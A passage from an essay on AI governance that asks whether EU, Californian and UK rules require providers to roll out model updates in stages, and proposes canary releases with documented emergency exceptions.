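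Some rules come closer to requiring staged updates. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes staged access among its examples of safety measures. A developer might give a risky new model to vetted users first and widen access later. That controls who can use the model, but doesn't require the developer to replace an old version gradually for people who already depend on it. California's law on the most powerful models requires developers to publish a report when they release a substantially changed version, but not to release it in stages. A small edit to a system prompt, like the one that made Claude Code worse in April 2026, probably wouldn't count as a substantial change.

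So none of these rules requires staged changes to a model already in service. Other national laws or AI companies' internal rules may require them, and the EU has not finished the technical standards that will support its AI Act. OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o episode come closest of any company's public promises, but no regulator enforces them. OpenAI also planned tests with volunteers, not a staged rollout to a random share of users.

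The AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system falls on the organisation that uses it, which may be the last to know that the model has changed. Reed and colleagues stress that developers know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers don't know the weaknesses. The duty could also cause a fleet-wide change. If 50 banks learn on the same morning that a shared model has become unreliable, all 50 may have to switch off their agents that day, whether or not their staff can take over the work.

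Financial regulation may reach the providers sooner. The EU already treats technology suppliers to banks as critical infrastructure, and Reed and colleagues expected the UK to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designated companies would have governance duties similar to those of the firms they supply. A committee of the UK Parliament has also recommended stress tests for AI in finance. One test could simulate a provider's update that changes the behaviour of many banks' agents on the same day. It would show whether the banks could cope, and the results might persuade a regulator that providers should release such updates gradually.

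Regulators would have to write such a rule carefully. Reed and colleagues point out that good monitoring produces evidence for a company's own liability, while a company with little monitoring can plausibly say it knew nothing. A provider that runs a canary, sees a small warning and continues could look worse in court than one that never ran one. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating the lack of a canary as a breach in itself.

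The rule would also need an exception for urgent fixes, and companies would be tempted to use it often. CrowdStrike regarded all its detection rules as urgent. Schneier and Raghavan argue that regulators should set the process companies use to test for failure, because no fixed list of tests can anticipate every fault. For updates, the regulator could require a canary release of at least a few minutes even in an emergency, and a written reason from a named person whenever the company shortens the normal wait. The regulator could then easily spot a company that gave the same reason for every update.
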